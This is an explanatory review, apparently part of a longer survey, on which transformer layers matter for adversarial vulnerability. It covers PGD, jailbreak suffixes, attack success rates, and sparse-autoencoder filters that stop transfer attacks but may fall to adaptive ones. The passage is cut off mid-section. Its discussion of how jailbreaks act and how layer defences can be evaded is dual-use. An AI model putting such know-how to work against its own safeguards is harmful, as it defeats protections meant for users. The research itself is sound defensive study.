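# Which transformer layers matter most for adversarial vulnerability

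## Layers, attacks and what it means for a layer to matter

An adversarial attack is a change to a model's input chosen to make the model fail. For example, a faint pattern over a photograph can make an image classifier give the wrong label, and a string of text at the end of a prompt can get a chatbot to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Most of the models discussed here are transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models and many image classifiers. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, from about a dozen in a small model to more than a hundred in a large one. Researchers have named particular layers as the important ones, often the first few and sometimes those nearer the middle. They disagree partly because "important" can refer to at least five different measurements.

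### From tokens to an output

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, and later models keep most of its design. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called the token embedding. The layers update these vectors in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the existing vector.

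Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. If $x_0$ is the embedding at some position, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward network in layer $l$, then the stream after layer $k$ is

$$x_k = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{k} (a_l + m_l).$$

The stream does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays in it until a later layer cancels it.

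The sum has a direct consequence for attacks. Run the model once on a clean input and once on the attacked version, and subtract:

$$\Delta x_k = \Delta x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{k} (\Delta a_l + \Delta m_l).$$

The first term is the attack's effect on the embedding. The rest is what the layers added because their own inputs had changed. By layer 10 the difference contains a contribution from every layer below, so "which layer caused it?" has no unique answer until someone says how to divide up the sum. (The formula also leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step. In the original design this step follows each addition and so rescales the stream itself, which makes the plain sum an approximation.)

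Three families of transformer matter here. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The model puts an extra learned vector in front of the patches, and after the last layer a classifier takes only that vector as input. The three sizes have 12, 24 and 32 layers. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is a language model built as an encoder, so every position can draw on the text to its left and right. It also has an extra marker at the front, whose final vector is used for classification, and it comes with 12 or 24 layers. Llama 3 is a decoder, which predicts the next token, and each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 32 layers for the 8-billion-parameter version, 80 for the 70-billion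 one and 126 for the 405-billion one. Layer 10 is therefore late in the smaller BERT, about a third of the way up the smallest Llama 3 and in the first tenth of the largest. Early, middle and late will mean roughly the first, second and last third of a model's layers.

Attacks also enter these families differently. Noise on an image can alter every patch embedding, but the extra classification vector doesn't change until attention in layer 1 mixes in information from the patches. Replacing a word in BERT alters one embedding, and attention then spreads the change in both directions. In a decoder, text added at the end of a prompt doesn't change earlier positions at any layer, because no position attends to later ones. The attack can affect the answer only through the information that later positions take from the added text. Two researchers may therefore reach different conclusions about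 the depth at which the same attack acts if one averages over all positions and the other looks only at the last.

### Stages of computation in a decoder

Different layers of a language model do different kinds of work. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers from decoder models, or swapped two neighbouring layers, without retraining. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Most of the damage came from changes at the two ends of the stack. Removing a middle layer did little, while removing the first was catastrophic in every model they tried. They proposed four stages of processing based on these results and a closer look inside the layers.

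Lad and colleagues describe four stages of processing. In the first, detokenization, attention in the early layers falls mostly on nearby positions and joins up the pieces into which tokenizers split longer or rarer words. The second, feature engineering, lasts until about the midpoint. They trained probes (simple classifiers on one layer's activations) to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences, and accuracy rose through the early layers and peaked in the middle. Yet when they applied the model's output step directly to the stream at those depths, a technique known as the logit lens, the prediction of the next token was still very uncertain. In the third stage, prediction ensembling, which starts about halfway through, neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common, peaking at around 85% of the depth. In the final stage, residual sharpening,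 neurons with the opposite effect outnumber them and the prediction narrows.

They describe the boundaries as approximate and say that one layer may take part in several stages. Their largest model had 6.9 billion parameters. The "robustness" in their title is robustness to missing layers, and they didn't test any attacks. A model's collapse without its first layer is not evidence that attacks succeed at that layer, because an attack leaves all the layers in place.

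Detokenization has the most support from other work. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) follows the process in twelve models and places it in the first 6–30% of layers. The exact depth depends on how a model encodes word order, not on its size. In a 32-layer model, that means somewhere between layer 2 and layer 10, which is a wide range for picking one layer.

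*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) gives a somewhat different account, which it calls "Guess-then-Refine". Early layers rank common tokens highest as a statistical guess, and later layers revise that guess. The model settles on function words in early layers but needs later layers for facts and reasoning. If that is right, the depth at which an attack changes the output should vary with the token being predicted, and a single layer number for a whole model would average over quite different cases.

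### Attacks and how researchers score them

For images the standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They fix a set $S$ of allowed perturbations, usually all those that move no pixel value by more than a small budget $\varepsilon$. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ in $S$ that makes the model's loss $L$ (its error on the true label $y$) as large as possible. The defender chooses the weights $\theta$ so that even this worst case is small:

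$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is adversarial training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

At each step, PGD computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves each pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and returns any pixel that has left the allowed range to that range ($\Pi$).

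The usual score is robust accuracy, which *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines as the share of inputs that a classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. Checking every perturbation is intractable, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs still classified correctly. This gives an upper bound, since a better attack might cause more errors. The RobustBench public leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, with perturbations of up to 8/255 on the small images of CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on the larger images of ImageNet. (Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so 8/255 is eight steps of brightness.) The score also depends on the choice of attack. A CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues had 46% accuracy against their strongest attack and more than 64% against weaker ones that had no direct access to the network.

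Text has no pixel values to adjust slightly, so attackers replace words. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that substitutes words while trying to keep the meaning, and used it to fool BERT and two older kinds of text classifier. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) checked four attacks of this type with human raters and a probabilistic analysis, and concluded that 96–99% of the attacks they analysed had not kept the meaning. If a substitution changes the meaning, a shift in BERT's internal representations may be the correct response to a different sentence, so measuring that shift layer by layer would not show where an error arises.

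An attack on a chatbot is called a jailbreak, an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it should refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe it as a transformation that turns a harmful base prompt into a new prompt, for instance by adding a suffix. An adversarial suffix is a string the attacker has optimised, either on the target model or on another model in the hope that it transfers. Researchers measure success by the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a search for certain phrases or another language model. Some researchers count one attempt per prompt and others pick the best of many, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that rates obtained in such different ways often cannot be meaningfully compared.

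The attack success rate can differ from 100% minus robust accuracy because it may count only images the classifier got right before the attack. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right when they are clean and 55 right under attack. Its robust accuracy is 55%, but the attack success rate on those 90 images is 35 of 90, or 39%, rather than 45%.

### Five meanings of "this layer matters"

When someone writes that layer 3 is the important layer for adversarial vulnerability, the claim may be any of these:

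1. The attack first changes the activations there.
2. The change becomes a wrong decision there.
3. The weights of a robustly trained model differ there.
4. A defence placed there works.
5. A detector placed there can tell attacked inputs from clean ones.

To find where an attack first changes the model's activations, a researcher compares the clean and attacked runs layer by layer. The embeddings always differ because the inputs do, so the researcher looks for the layer where the difference becomes large, which requires a way to measure it. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) weights activations by their effect on the loss $\ell$. It gives each layer $i$, with activations $h_i$, the score $a_i = \lVert (\partial \ell/\partial h_i)\, h_i \rVert_2$, and compares the scores for clean and attacked text. A layer's score can change a lot even when its activations barely move, if the later layers have become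 more sensitive to them.

Finding where the model makes the wrong decision requires a readout or an intervention. For a readout, one can apply the model's output step after each layer, as with the logit lens, and see where the wrong answer takes the lead. For an intervention, one can run the attacked input, overwrite some activations with those from the clean run, and see whether the right answer returns. Only some activations should be overwritten, because replacing the whole residual stream at any layer makes everything above it match the clean run, which restores the right answer whichever layer is chosen.

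*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), which studies models that combine images and text, is the clearest case for weights. Adversarial fine-tuning had changed the function of the first block, and replacing only the embedding layer raised robust accuracy from 0% to 55.0% for one such model, FARE. This is good evidence about where training added the protection, but it doesn't show where the damage happens in an unprotected model. An early layer may just be a convenient place to remove a perturbation that would otherwise do its harm in a much later layer.

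A defence that works at one depth and fails at another seems like the most practical evidence that a layer matters. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features, as a filter inside the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Attacks optimised on the unfiltered model succeeded 58.8% of the time without the filter, 0.0% with it at layer 7 and 59.6% with it at layer 23. But these were transfer attacks, and an adaptive attack, optimised against the filtered model, is a harder test.

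Results for other defences are less clear. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) favours adding random noise in one of the first three layers of an image model, but it did not compare depths in its vision transformer, where noise was added only after the first block. *Where to Defend?* (2026) studies a transformer that encodes sentences for radio transmission. The most reliable defence was the one matched to the attacked layer, though defences trained nearer the input occasionally did better. So even within one system, the most damaged layer is not necessarily the best one to defend.

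Detection is the easiest of the five to mistake for something else. A probe shows that information is present in a layer, but as the "bank" experiment showed, information can be present well before it affects the output. A powerful attack can also be easy to detect. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that even simple detectors catch AutoAttack at 8/255 almost perfectly.

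### An invented example

Take an image transformer with 12 layers. The model and all its numbers are invented.

| Meaning | What the researcher finds | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| First change | The gap between clean and attacked streams jumps from 3% to 20% of the stream's length | 2 |
| Wrong decision | The output step, applied after each layer, first favours the wrong label | 9 |
| Robust weights | One layer transplanted from an adversarially trained copy helps more than any other | 1 |
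| Defence | A filter gives the highest robust accuracy | 4 |
| Detection | A probe separates attacked from clean images best | 7 |

These results could support five papers that each name a different layer as the critical one, and all five would be correct. The findings are also consistent with each other. The perturbation is slight at first, grows from layer 2 onwards and changes the label at layer 9. The filter works best at layer 4, where the perturbation is still small enough to remove without badly damaging the image's other features. At layer 7 the perturbation is larger, which gives the probe more to detect. Someone who placed the filter at layer 9 because the label changes there would get worse results than at layer 4.

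In real models, the five layers may be less scattered than this. "Why early layers are expected to matter" gives gradient and embedding arguments that several of them should fall near the input, and "How to compare layers fairly" sets out the tests that a claim about any of them has to pass. "Following a perturbation from the first layer to the last" covers first change, wrong decision and detection, and "At what depth jailbreaks take effect in language models" covers the same three for jailbreaks. "Choosing which layers to retrain" covers robust weights. "Choosing the layer to perturb during adversarial training" and "Choosing where to insert a sparse filter" cover where a defence works best.

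## Why early layers are expected to matter

The expectation that early layers matter most comes from work on image classifiers. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) compared the effects of adversarially retraining only the early layers or only the late ones, and traced susceptibility to "early layers and low-level feature extraction". It attributed this to attacked images producing feature vectors, even near the input, that ordinary images don't.

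That finding concerns particular trained networks, but there are also reasons to look near the input first that would apply even to a transformer nobody has measured. One concerns the gradient that an attacker follows, and another the resemblance between early activations and token embeddings. None of the papers discussed below states either argument in full, so both are reconstructed from parts of several papers. Work on faster adversarial training and on superposition (the packing of many features into few dimensions) adds two more reasons, which the papers do state explicitly.

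### The backpropagation argument

Attacks such as PGD follow the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the input. Let $x_k$ again be the residual stream after layer $k$, in a model with $N$ layers, and let $J_k$ be that layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that converts a small change before the layer into the resulting change after it. By the chain rule, the gradient at the embedding is

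$$\nabla_{x_0} L = J_1^\top J_2^\top \cdots J_N^\top \,\nabla_{x_N} L .$$

Backpropagation computes this product from the right, starting with the gradient at the output and multiplying by each layer's Jacobian from the last layer to the first. For an image, one more step takes the gradient from the patch embeddings to the pixels.

An attacker on text has to swap whole tokens, but the gradient still helps rank the possible swaps. At each chosen position, the attack in *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) takes the gradient with respect to the token's embedding, shortlists the 50 vocabulary tokens with the largest estimated rise in loss, and then runs the model on those candidates to measure their actual effect.

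Changing an early layer should disrupt an attack more than changing a late one, for two reasons. First, the gradient an attacker uses must pass through the Jacobians of the early layers last, just before it reaches the input. Second, a change to an early layer alters the activations that all later layers receive, and so alters their Jacobians too, whereas a change to a late layer leaves most of the computation as it was.

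The nearest thing to a published version is older than most work on transformers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, trained convolutional networks with adversarial noise added to the hidden layers as well as the input. They wrote the chain rule as a recursion, in which the gradient at one layer is the gradient at the next layer times the derivative between the two:

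$$g_{m-1} = g_m \cdot \frac{\partial z_m}{\partial z_{m-1}} .$$

Here $z_m$ is the output of hidden layer $m$. The recursion was useful because ordinary training already computes every $g_m$, so finding the noise for each hidden layer takes almost no extra computation. They also found that adding the noise to shallow layers was enough, though they didn't derive this from the recursion. They cared about hidden layers because sharp variations in a hidden representation propagate forward through the later layers and lead to wrong predictions.

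*DeepProv* (2025) found that repairing a single early layer achieved, on average across its models, about 85% of the improvement from repairing all layers. In the best case, repairing layer 0 of a network called Ember-DNN raised accuracy on adversarial data by 77% and lowered accuracy on benign data by 4%. The paper gives the same forward explanation, attributing the result to the "immediate impact of adversarial perturbations on the first layers", which then spreads to the rest.

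A perturbation reaches the early layers first, but this doesn't fully explain why a repair there would work better than one in the late layers. The perturbation also has to pass through the last layer before it can change the answer, so a repair at any layer could stop it.

### Adding a filter to the chain

Suppose a defender inserts a filter after layer $k$ that acts on the whole residual stream, and let $P$ be the filter's Jacobian. The attacker's gradient becomes

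$$\nabla_{x_0} L = J_1^\top \cdots J_k^\top \, P^\top \, \tilde J_{k+1}^\top \cdots \tilde J_N^\top \,\nabla_{x_N} L ,$$

where a tilde marks a Jacobian evaluated at the filtered activations. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* writes the gradient for its filtered language models in this form, with everything before the filter collected into one factor and everything after it into another. $P$ appears once whether $k$ is 3 or 30. Multiplication also has no preference for factors near one end, so the chain rule alone gives no reason to put the filter early.

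The same holds if the defender changes a layer's weights instead. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so its Jacobian is $I + D_k$, where $D_k$ is the derivative of what the layer adds. (This is exact when the normalisation sits inside the layers, as it does in Llama.) Expanding the product of 12 such Jacobians gives $2^{12} = 4096$ terms, one for each set of layers that a signal could pass through while skipping the rest. $D_1$ and $D_{12}$ each appear in exactly half of the terms.

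The position of a filter can still make a large difference, as a small example shows. A network has two inputs and a single layer, which multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $M$. The output is the sum of the two resulting coordinates weighted by $w$, or $w^\top M x$, so its gradient with respect to $x$ is $M^\top w$. The filter $P$ deletes the second coordinate.

In network A,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = (1, 0).$$

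The layer maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1 + x_2,\; x_2)$, and the output is the first coordinate, $x_1 + x_2$, so the gradient is $(1,1)$. The filter $P$ works better before the layer than after it, because it then deletes $x_2$ before the layer can add it to $x_1$, which reduces the gradient to $(1,0)$. After the layer, $P$ only deletes a coordinate that the output doesn't use, so the gradient remains $(1,1)$.

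In network B,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = (0, 1).$$

Now the layer puts the sum in the second coordinate, which is the one the output uses. The output is again $x_1 + x_2$ with gradient $(1,1)$, and an early $P$ again reduces the gradient to $(1,0)$. But a late $P$ deletes the sum, so the gradient becomes $(0,0)$ and the model is useless because it outputs zero for every input.

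The last column below assumes an attacker who can move each input by at most 0.1.

| Network | Filter | Output | Gradient | Largest change the attacker can cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | $x_1 + x_2$ | (1, 1) | 0.2 |
| A | before the layer | $x_1$ | (1, 0) | 0.1 |
| A | after the layer | $x_1 + x_2$ | (1, 1) | 0.2 |
| B | none | $x_1 + x_2$ | (1, 1) | 0.2 |
| B | before the layer | $x_1$ | (1, 0) | 0.1 |
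| B | after the layer | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Without a filter, A and B compute the same function, but $P$ cuts the gradient most when placed early in A and late in B. The position of the largest cut depends on which coordinate each network uses to store the quantity that the output depends on. A filter that scales all directions equally doesn't have this dependence. For example, halving the whole vector gives a gradient of $(0.5, 0.5)$ in either network at either position.

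Network B also shows why a low gradient is not enough. The late filter reduces the gradient to zero but makes the model useless. The early filter has a drawback too, because the output no longer depends on $x_2$, which is a serious loss unless $x_2$ was mostly noise.

The example leaves out the second step of the backpropagation argument because a linear layer has the same Jacobian for every input. In a real transformer, the Jacobians depend on the activations. In a 32-layer model, a filter after layer 3 changes the inputs to 29 layers, while one after layer 28 changes the inputs to only four. How much the earlier filter helps depends on the attacker. If the attack was optimised on the unfiltered model and then transferred, it followed gradients that no longer apply, and more change downstream makes the mismatch larger. An adaptive attacker differentiates through the filtered model and gets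 the correct new Jacobians. The chain rule doesn't determine whether these are easier or harder to exploit than the old ones.

Because a change to an early layer affects everything downstream, it can also damage the model. When Lad and colleagues deleted or swapped the first layer in GPT-2 and Pythia models, the predictions spread thinly over many tokens rather than collapsing onto one constant token, as if the later layers had received very little usable information. A filter is much milder than a deletion, but part of the apparent robustness from an early filter may be similar damage, since a model that can no longer follow a prompt properly will also fail to follow a jailbreak.

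### Early activations resemble token embeddings

If the chain rule gives no reason to favor any layer, any advantage of early layers must come from what their activations contain. One proposal, the embedding-similarity argument, is that the vector at each position still mostly resembles its token's embedding after the first few layers. A filter placed there therefore acts on something close to the input, and an attack on the input is still in its original form.

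Filtering out an attack at the embeddings, rather than in a later layer, helps most with text. If an attacker replaces one word in a 200-token review, a filter at the embeddings has to correct one vector. In BERT, a filter one layer later may have to correct small errors in all 200 vectors, after the model has started to compute with the errors. The advantage is smaller for image noise, which is spread over the patches from the start.

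*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* gives a similar explanation, that early filters succeed because they act before adversarial features are "fully formed", but it doesn't mention any resemblance to embeddings.

In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) measured both parts of this argument, how closely a perturbed input resembles the original and how the difference spreads through the layers, though for a different purpose. They used a 12-layer BERT that classifies IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. They perturbed each review by replacing one token with its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary, measured by cosine similarity between embeddings. For each of 500 reviews, they kept the five replacements that shifted the embeddings least and tracked the shift through the layers.

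The average distance between the original and the perturbed activations grew with depth, except at the last layer, where it fell. The variation between cases grew too. Conti and colleagues attribute the fall to fine-tuning, which adapts the last layer to the classification task.

They tested the resemblance by finding the vocabulary embedding closest to the activation at a given position. In one review, the activation at the position of "ashamed" stayed closest to the embedding of "ashamed" through layer 9. At layer 10 the closest match was the marker that BERT places at the end of a text, with "ashamed" second. By layer 11 "ashamed" was no longer among the five closest matches, which at layer 12 included "2005", "courses" and "productive". They place the general decline in resemblance at about layer 8. In this model, activations therefore resemble their tokens for roughly the first two thirds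 of the layers, which is longer than "early" usually implies.

These results give only limited support to the embedding-similarity argument, because Conti and colleagues chose replacements that preserve meaning rather than ones optimised to attack the model. The mildest were mostly swaps of punctuation marks and numbers. The effect of an optimised swap might spread quite differently. *How Perturbations Propagate* has a design that could settle this, because it pairs every adversarial swap with a random-token swap at the same position, so any difference between the two comes from the optimisation.

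The distances are also absolute, so if activations become longer with depth, the distance between two of them can grow even when the relative difference stays the same. A vector can also be closest to the embedding of "ashamed" and yet have taken on a good deal of context. Conti and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT in which Gino Brunner and others make the same point, that being able to recover a token from a vector doesn't mean the vector still represents the same information.

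Even taken at face value, the growth with depth can be interpreted in two ways. Conti and colleagues conclude that the first layers "appear to be more robust to perturbations" and are therefore safer to use when explaining a model's behaviour. Someone designing a defence could conclude from the same curve that perturbations are easiest to remove in the first layers. Both conclusions can be true, but only the second is a reason to put a defence in those layers, and the experiment didn't test any defences.

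### The objection from intent

Defending so close to the input faces a serious objection, because whether a request is harmful depends on how its words combine. "How do I kill a process in Linux?" and "How do I kill a person?" share most of their tokens, so a filter that works on activations resembling single tokens has little information to tell them apart.

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (2024) reports measurements that fit the objection. It compared the hidden states that normal, harmful and adversarial prompts produce in a 32-layer model. In layers 0 to 10, the states were very similar across all three prompt types. From layer 11 onwards, the states for normal prompts had little similarity to those for the other two types.

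High similarity between early-layer activations for harmless and harmful prompts is only indirect evidence that those layers lack information about intent. Suppose harmless prompts produce activations near $(10, 1)$ and harmful ones near $(10, -1)$. The cosine similarity between these vectors is 0.98, but the sign of the second coordinate separates the two groups perfectly. A large component that all prompts share can hide a small one that differs. Stronger evidence would come from training probes on the early layers and finding that they fail, preferably on prompts that share most of their vocabulary.

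The objection also applies more to filters that judge whether a request is harmful than to filters that only clean up the input, because only the first kind needs information about intent. If an attacker has appended a string of odd tokens to a harmful request, an early filter may only need to disrupt the effect of those tokens. The later layers can then judge the request, and the model's safety training can produce a refusal as usual. An early filter could therefore work well against optimised suffixes, but it should do little against a jailbreak in fluent English, such as a request presented as fiction, which contains no odd tokens to clean.

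### YOPO and the first layer

A more formal argument for the first layer comes from work on speeding up adversarial training. Training with PGD is slow because each step of the attack needs a full forward and backward pass through the network. *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2019) proposed a method called YOPO that confines most of this work to the first layer.

They split the chain rule just after that layer. Let $f_0$ be the first layer, $\theta_0$ its weights, $\eta$ the perturbation, $\ell$ the loss, and $p$ the derivative of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. Then

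$$\nabla_\eta \ell = p \cdot \frac{\partial f_0(x+\eta,\theta_0)}{\partial \eta} .$$

PGD recomputes $p$ at every step. YOPO computes $p$, holds it fixed for $n$ steps that involve only the first layer, and repeats this cycle $m$ times. With $m=5$ and $n=3$, it takes 15 steps with five full passes.

The justification is a theorem based on Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from control theory about how to steer a system optimally. Zhang and colleagues treat the layers as the successive moments of such a system, with the defender choosing the weights and the attacker choosing the perturbation. For each layer $t$ they define a quantity which, apart from a regularisation term, is

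$$H_t(x, p, \theta_t) = p \cdot f_t(x, \theta_t) .$$

Under certain smoothness and convexity conditions, the best weights for layer $t$ optimise $H_t$, and the best perturbation optimises $H_0$. The weights of later layers don't appear in $H_0$, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the adversary is coupled only with the first layer's parameters.

The theorem singles out layer 1 only because the attacker's perturbation enters there, so it does not prove that vulnerability resides in that layer. $H_0$ contains $p$, which is the product of the Jacobians of all the later layers with the gradient at the output. The theorem separates the first factor from the others without making the others less important. If the attacker could perturb the activations after layer 10 instead, the same derivation would single out layer 11. The derivation would also apply equally to a robust network and a fragile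 one.

The experiments are more informative about depth than the theorem. The table gives results for Wide ResNet34, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Perturbations are at most 8/255, and robust accuracy is measured with 20 steps of PGD.

| Training | Full passes per batch | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 47.04% | 2,713 minutes |
| YOPO, $m=5$, $n=3$ | 5 | 47.98% | 476 minutes |
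| YOPO, $m=3$, $n=5$ | 3 | 43.04% | 299 minutes |

Part of the time saved comes from shorter training, with 40 passes through the data instead of 105. YOPO with five refreshes matched PGD, so the derivatives of the later layers must change slowly enough for an attacker to reuse them for a few steps. Both versions of YOPO take 15 steps through the first layer, but the one that refreshed $p$ only three times had about five points lower robust accuracy. In a smaller network, PreAct-Res18, the gap was 6.5 points. The two versions also use different numbers of gradients in each weight update, so stale derivatives may not explain the whole gap. Still, the need to refresh the later layers' derivatives suggests that those layers matter to the attack.

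### Superposition and compounding interference

The remaining argument starts from how networks store information. Many researchers think of an activation as a sum of features, each with its own direction. A layer with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more features if their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it works because few features are active at once, which usually keeps the interference between them small.

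Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attackers exploit this interference. If a target feature overlaps with feature $i$ by $\epsilon_i$, and the attacker activates feature $i$ by $\delta_i$, then the target feature appears to be active by

$$\sum_i \delta_i \epsilon_i .$$

If 400 features each overlap with the target by 0.05 and an attacker raises each by 0.01, each contributes only 0.0005, which the network would normally suppress as noise, but together they contribute 0.2. This would also explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise to people, since the attacker slightly changes hundreds of features unrelated to the target.

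Gorton and Lewis also claim that the vulnerability "compounds across layers" because false activations in one layer become part of the next layer's input, where the attacker can use them to create more. If so, a small disturbance near the input grows as it passes through the layers and would be easiest to stop in an early layer.

Whether the false activation grows depends on how much each layer amplifies or shrinks it, which they didn't measure. If each layer multiplies it by 1.1, it is about 3 times as large after 12 layers and 21 times as large after 32. With a factor of 0.9, it falls to 28% of its original size after 12 layers and 3% after 32. Networks can suppress small interference, so a factor below 1 is quite possible for some layers.

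Their experiments don't settle this either. Most use a toy model that squeezes 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. This is good causal evidence for a link in the toy model, but with only one hidden layer, nothing could compound across layers. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could only show that sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations of robust versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition.

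Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, dispute the general link between superposition and vulnerability, and also examine separate layers. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many neurons a layer would need to hold its features without interference, and compared this number before and after adversarial training. If superposition causes vulnerability, the number should always fall. It fell by up to 60% in networks that had to distinguish ten classes, but as much as doubled in networks that had to distinguish two. Wide networks were more likely to gain features, and narrow ones to lose them.

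In ResNet-18, adversarial training reduced the number of features in the early layers and increased it sharply in the deeper ones. This gives some support to early layers having a special role, since robust training removed potential interference there. But the network became more robust even though interference presumably had more room to grow in its deeper layers, which is hard to reconcile with simple compounding. Bereska and colleagues also counted features in Pythia-70M, a small language model that had not undergone adversarial training. The count grew in the early layers, shrank in the middle and rose again later, so even the amount of superposition an attacker could exploit doesn't increase steadily with depth.

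*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) also provides evidence against simple compounding. It attached a classifier to each layer of an image network and attacked these classifiers one at a time. Attacks that fooled the early layers didn't fool the middle or late ones, though they should have if every disturbance near the input grew as it passed through the network. To change the final answer, an attacker has to find a perturbation that later layers amplify, so those layers help determine which perturbations succeed.

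Two other papers support the superposition explanation but add little about depth. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predicted which perturbation would best exploit the interference in small synthetic networks. PGD's attacks pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with zero for random perturbations. They also found that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, so removing it wouldn't remove every attack. Their results extend to a vision transformer, but they had added a narrow layer to force superposition, and an ordinary transformer may have its interference at other depths.

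Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that Gorton and Lewis got their toy-model result because adversarial training makes the model drop fragile features, leaving fewer to overlap. In data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. However, the strong features had 30 times the amplitude of the weak ones, and Elimadi limited the main comparison to settings where adversarial training was already known to drop more features. The model also has only one hidden layer, so it can't show where in a deep network the features would disappear.

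### What each argument predicts

The arguments for starting with the early layers are often grouped together, but they lead to different predictions, which experiments could distinguish.

| Argument | Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain rule alone | No depth is best in general, and the best layer changes with the kind of filter | Many unrelated filters, matched for their damage to clean accuracy, all work best early |
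| More change downstream | Early filters lead against transfer attacks and lose much of that lead against adaptive ones | The lead is just as large against adaptive attacks |
| Embedding similarity | Filters work best next to the embeddings and get worse as tokens become harder to recover; they stop odd strings but not fluent jailbreaks | A filter some way up the stack clearly beats one in the first few layers |
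| Little early information about intent | Detectors of harmful requests fail in the early layers and succeed later | A probe in the first few layers separates harmful from harmless prompts with similar wording |
| First-layer coupling (YOPO) | Attackers can reuse the later layers' derivatives for a few steps; nothing follows about where to defend | Attacks that reuse these derivatives are much weaker from the start |
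| Compounding interference | A perturbation grows relative to the stream as it moves up, and reducing interference helps most early | The relative size levels off or shrinks in the middle layers |

One result goes against the strict form of the embedding-similarity argument. In Qwen2.5-7B, the sparse filter stopped every transferred attack at layer 7 but let 31.6% through at layer 3, which is closer to the embeddings.

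## How to compare layers fairly

That gap between layer 3 and layer 7 could mean that the sparse filter suits layer 7 better. But the filter may also have altered the activations more at layer 7, or done more general damage to the model there, and either could stop attacks for reasons unrelated to depth. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to decide what "matters" means, which attack to use, what to do to each layer and how strongly, how much loss of normal performance to accept, and which controls to run. It's best to make these decisions in that order and before running anything, because someone who picks the attack or the intervention strength after seeing the results can often find a setting that favours the layer they prefer.

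### The question and the attack

Researchers should first choose one meaning of "matters", since each needs a different experiment. They should then use the same attack for every layer, with the same inputs, budget, number of attempts and judge. They can either optimise the attacked inputs once on the unmodified model and replay them against every modified version, or run a new attack of equal effort against each version. Replaying takes much less compute, but it tests each version only against transfer attacks.

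### Why strength has to be matched

An attack on the input has the same budget whichever layer one studies. Many experiments also add something inside the model, such as random noise, an adversarial perturbation or a steering vector (a vector added to the residual stream to shift the model's behaviour). The effect of this addition depends on its size relative to the activation it is added to, and activation norms usually grow with depth.

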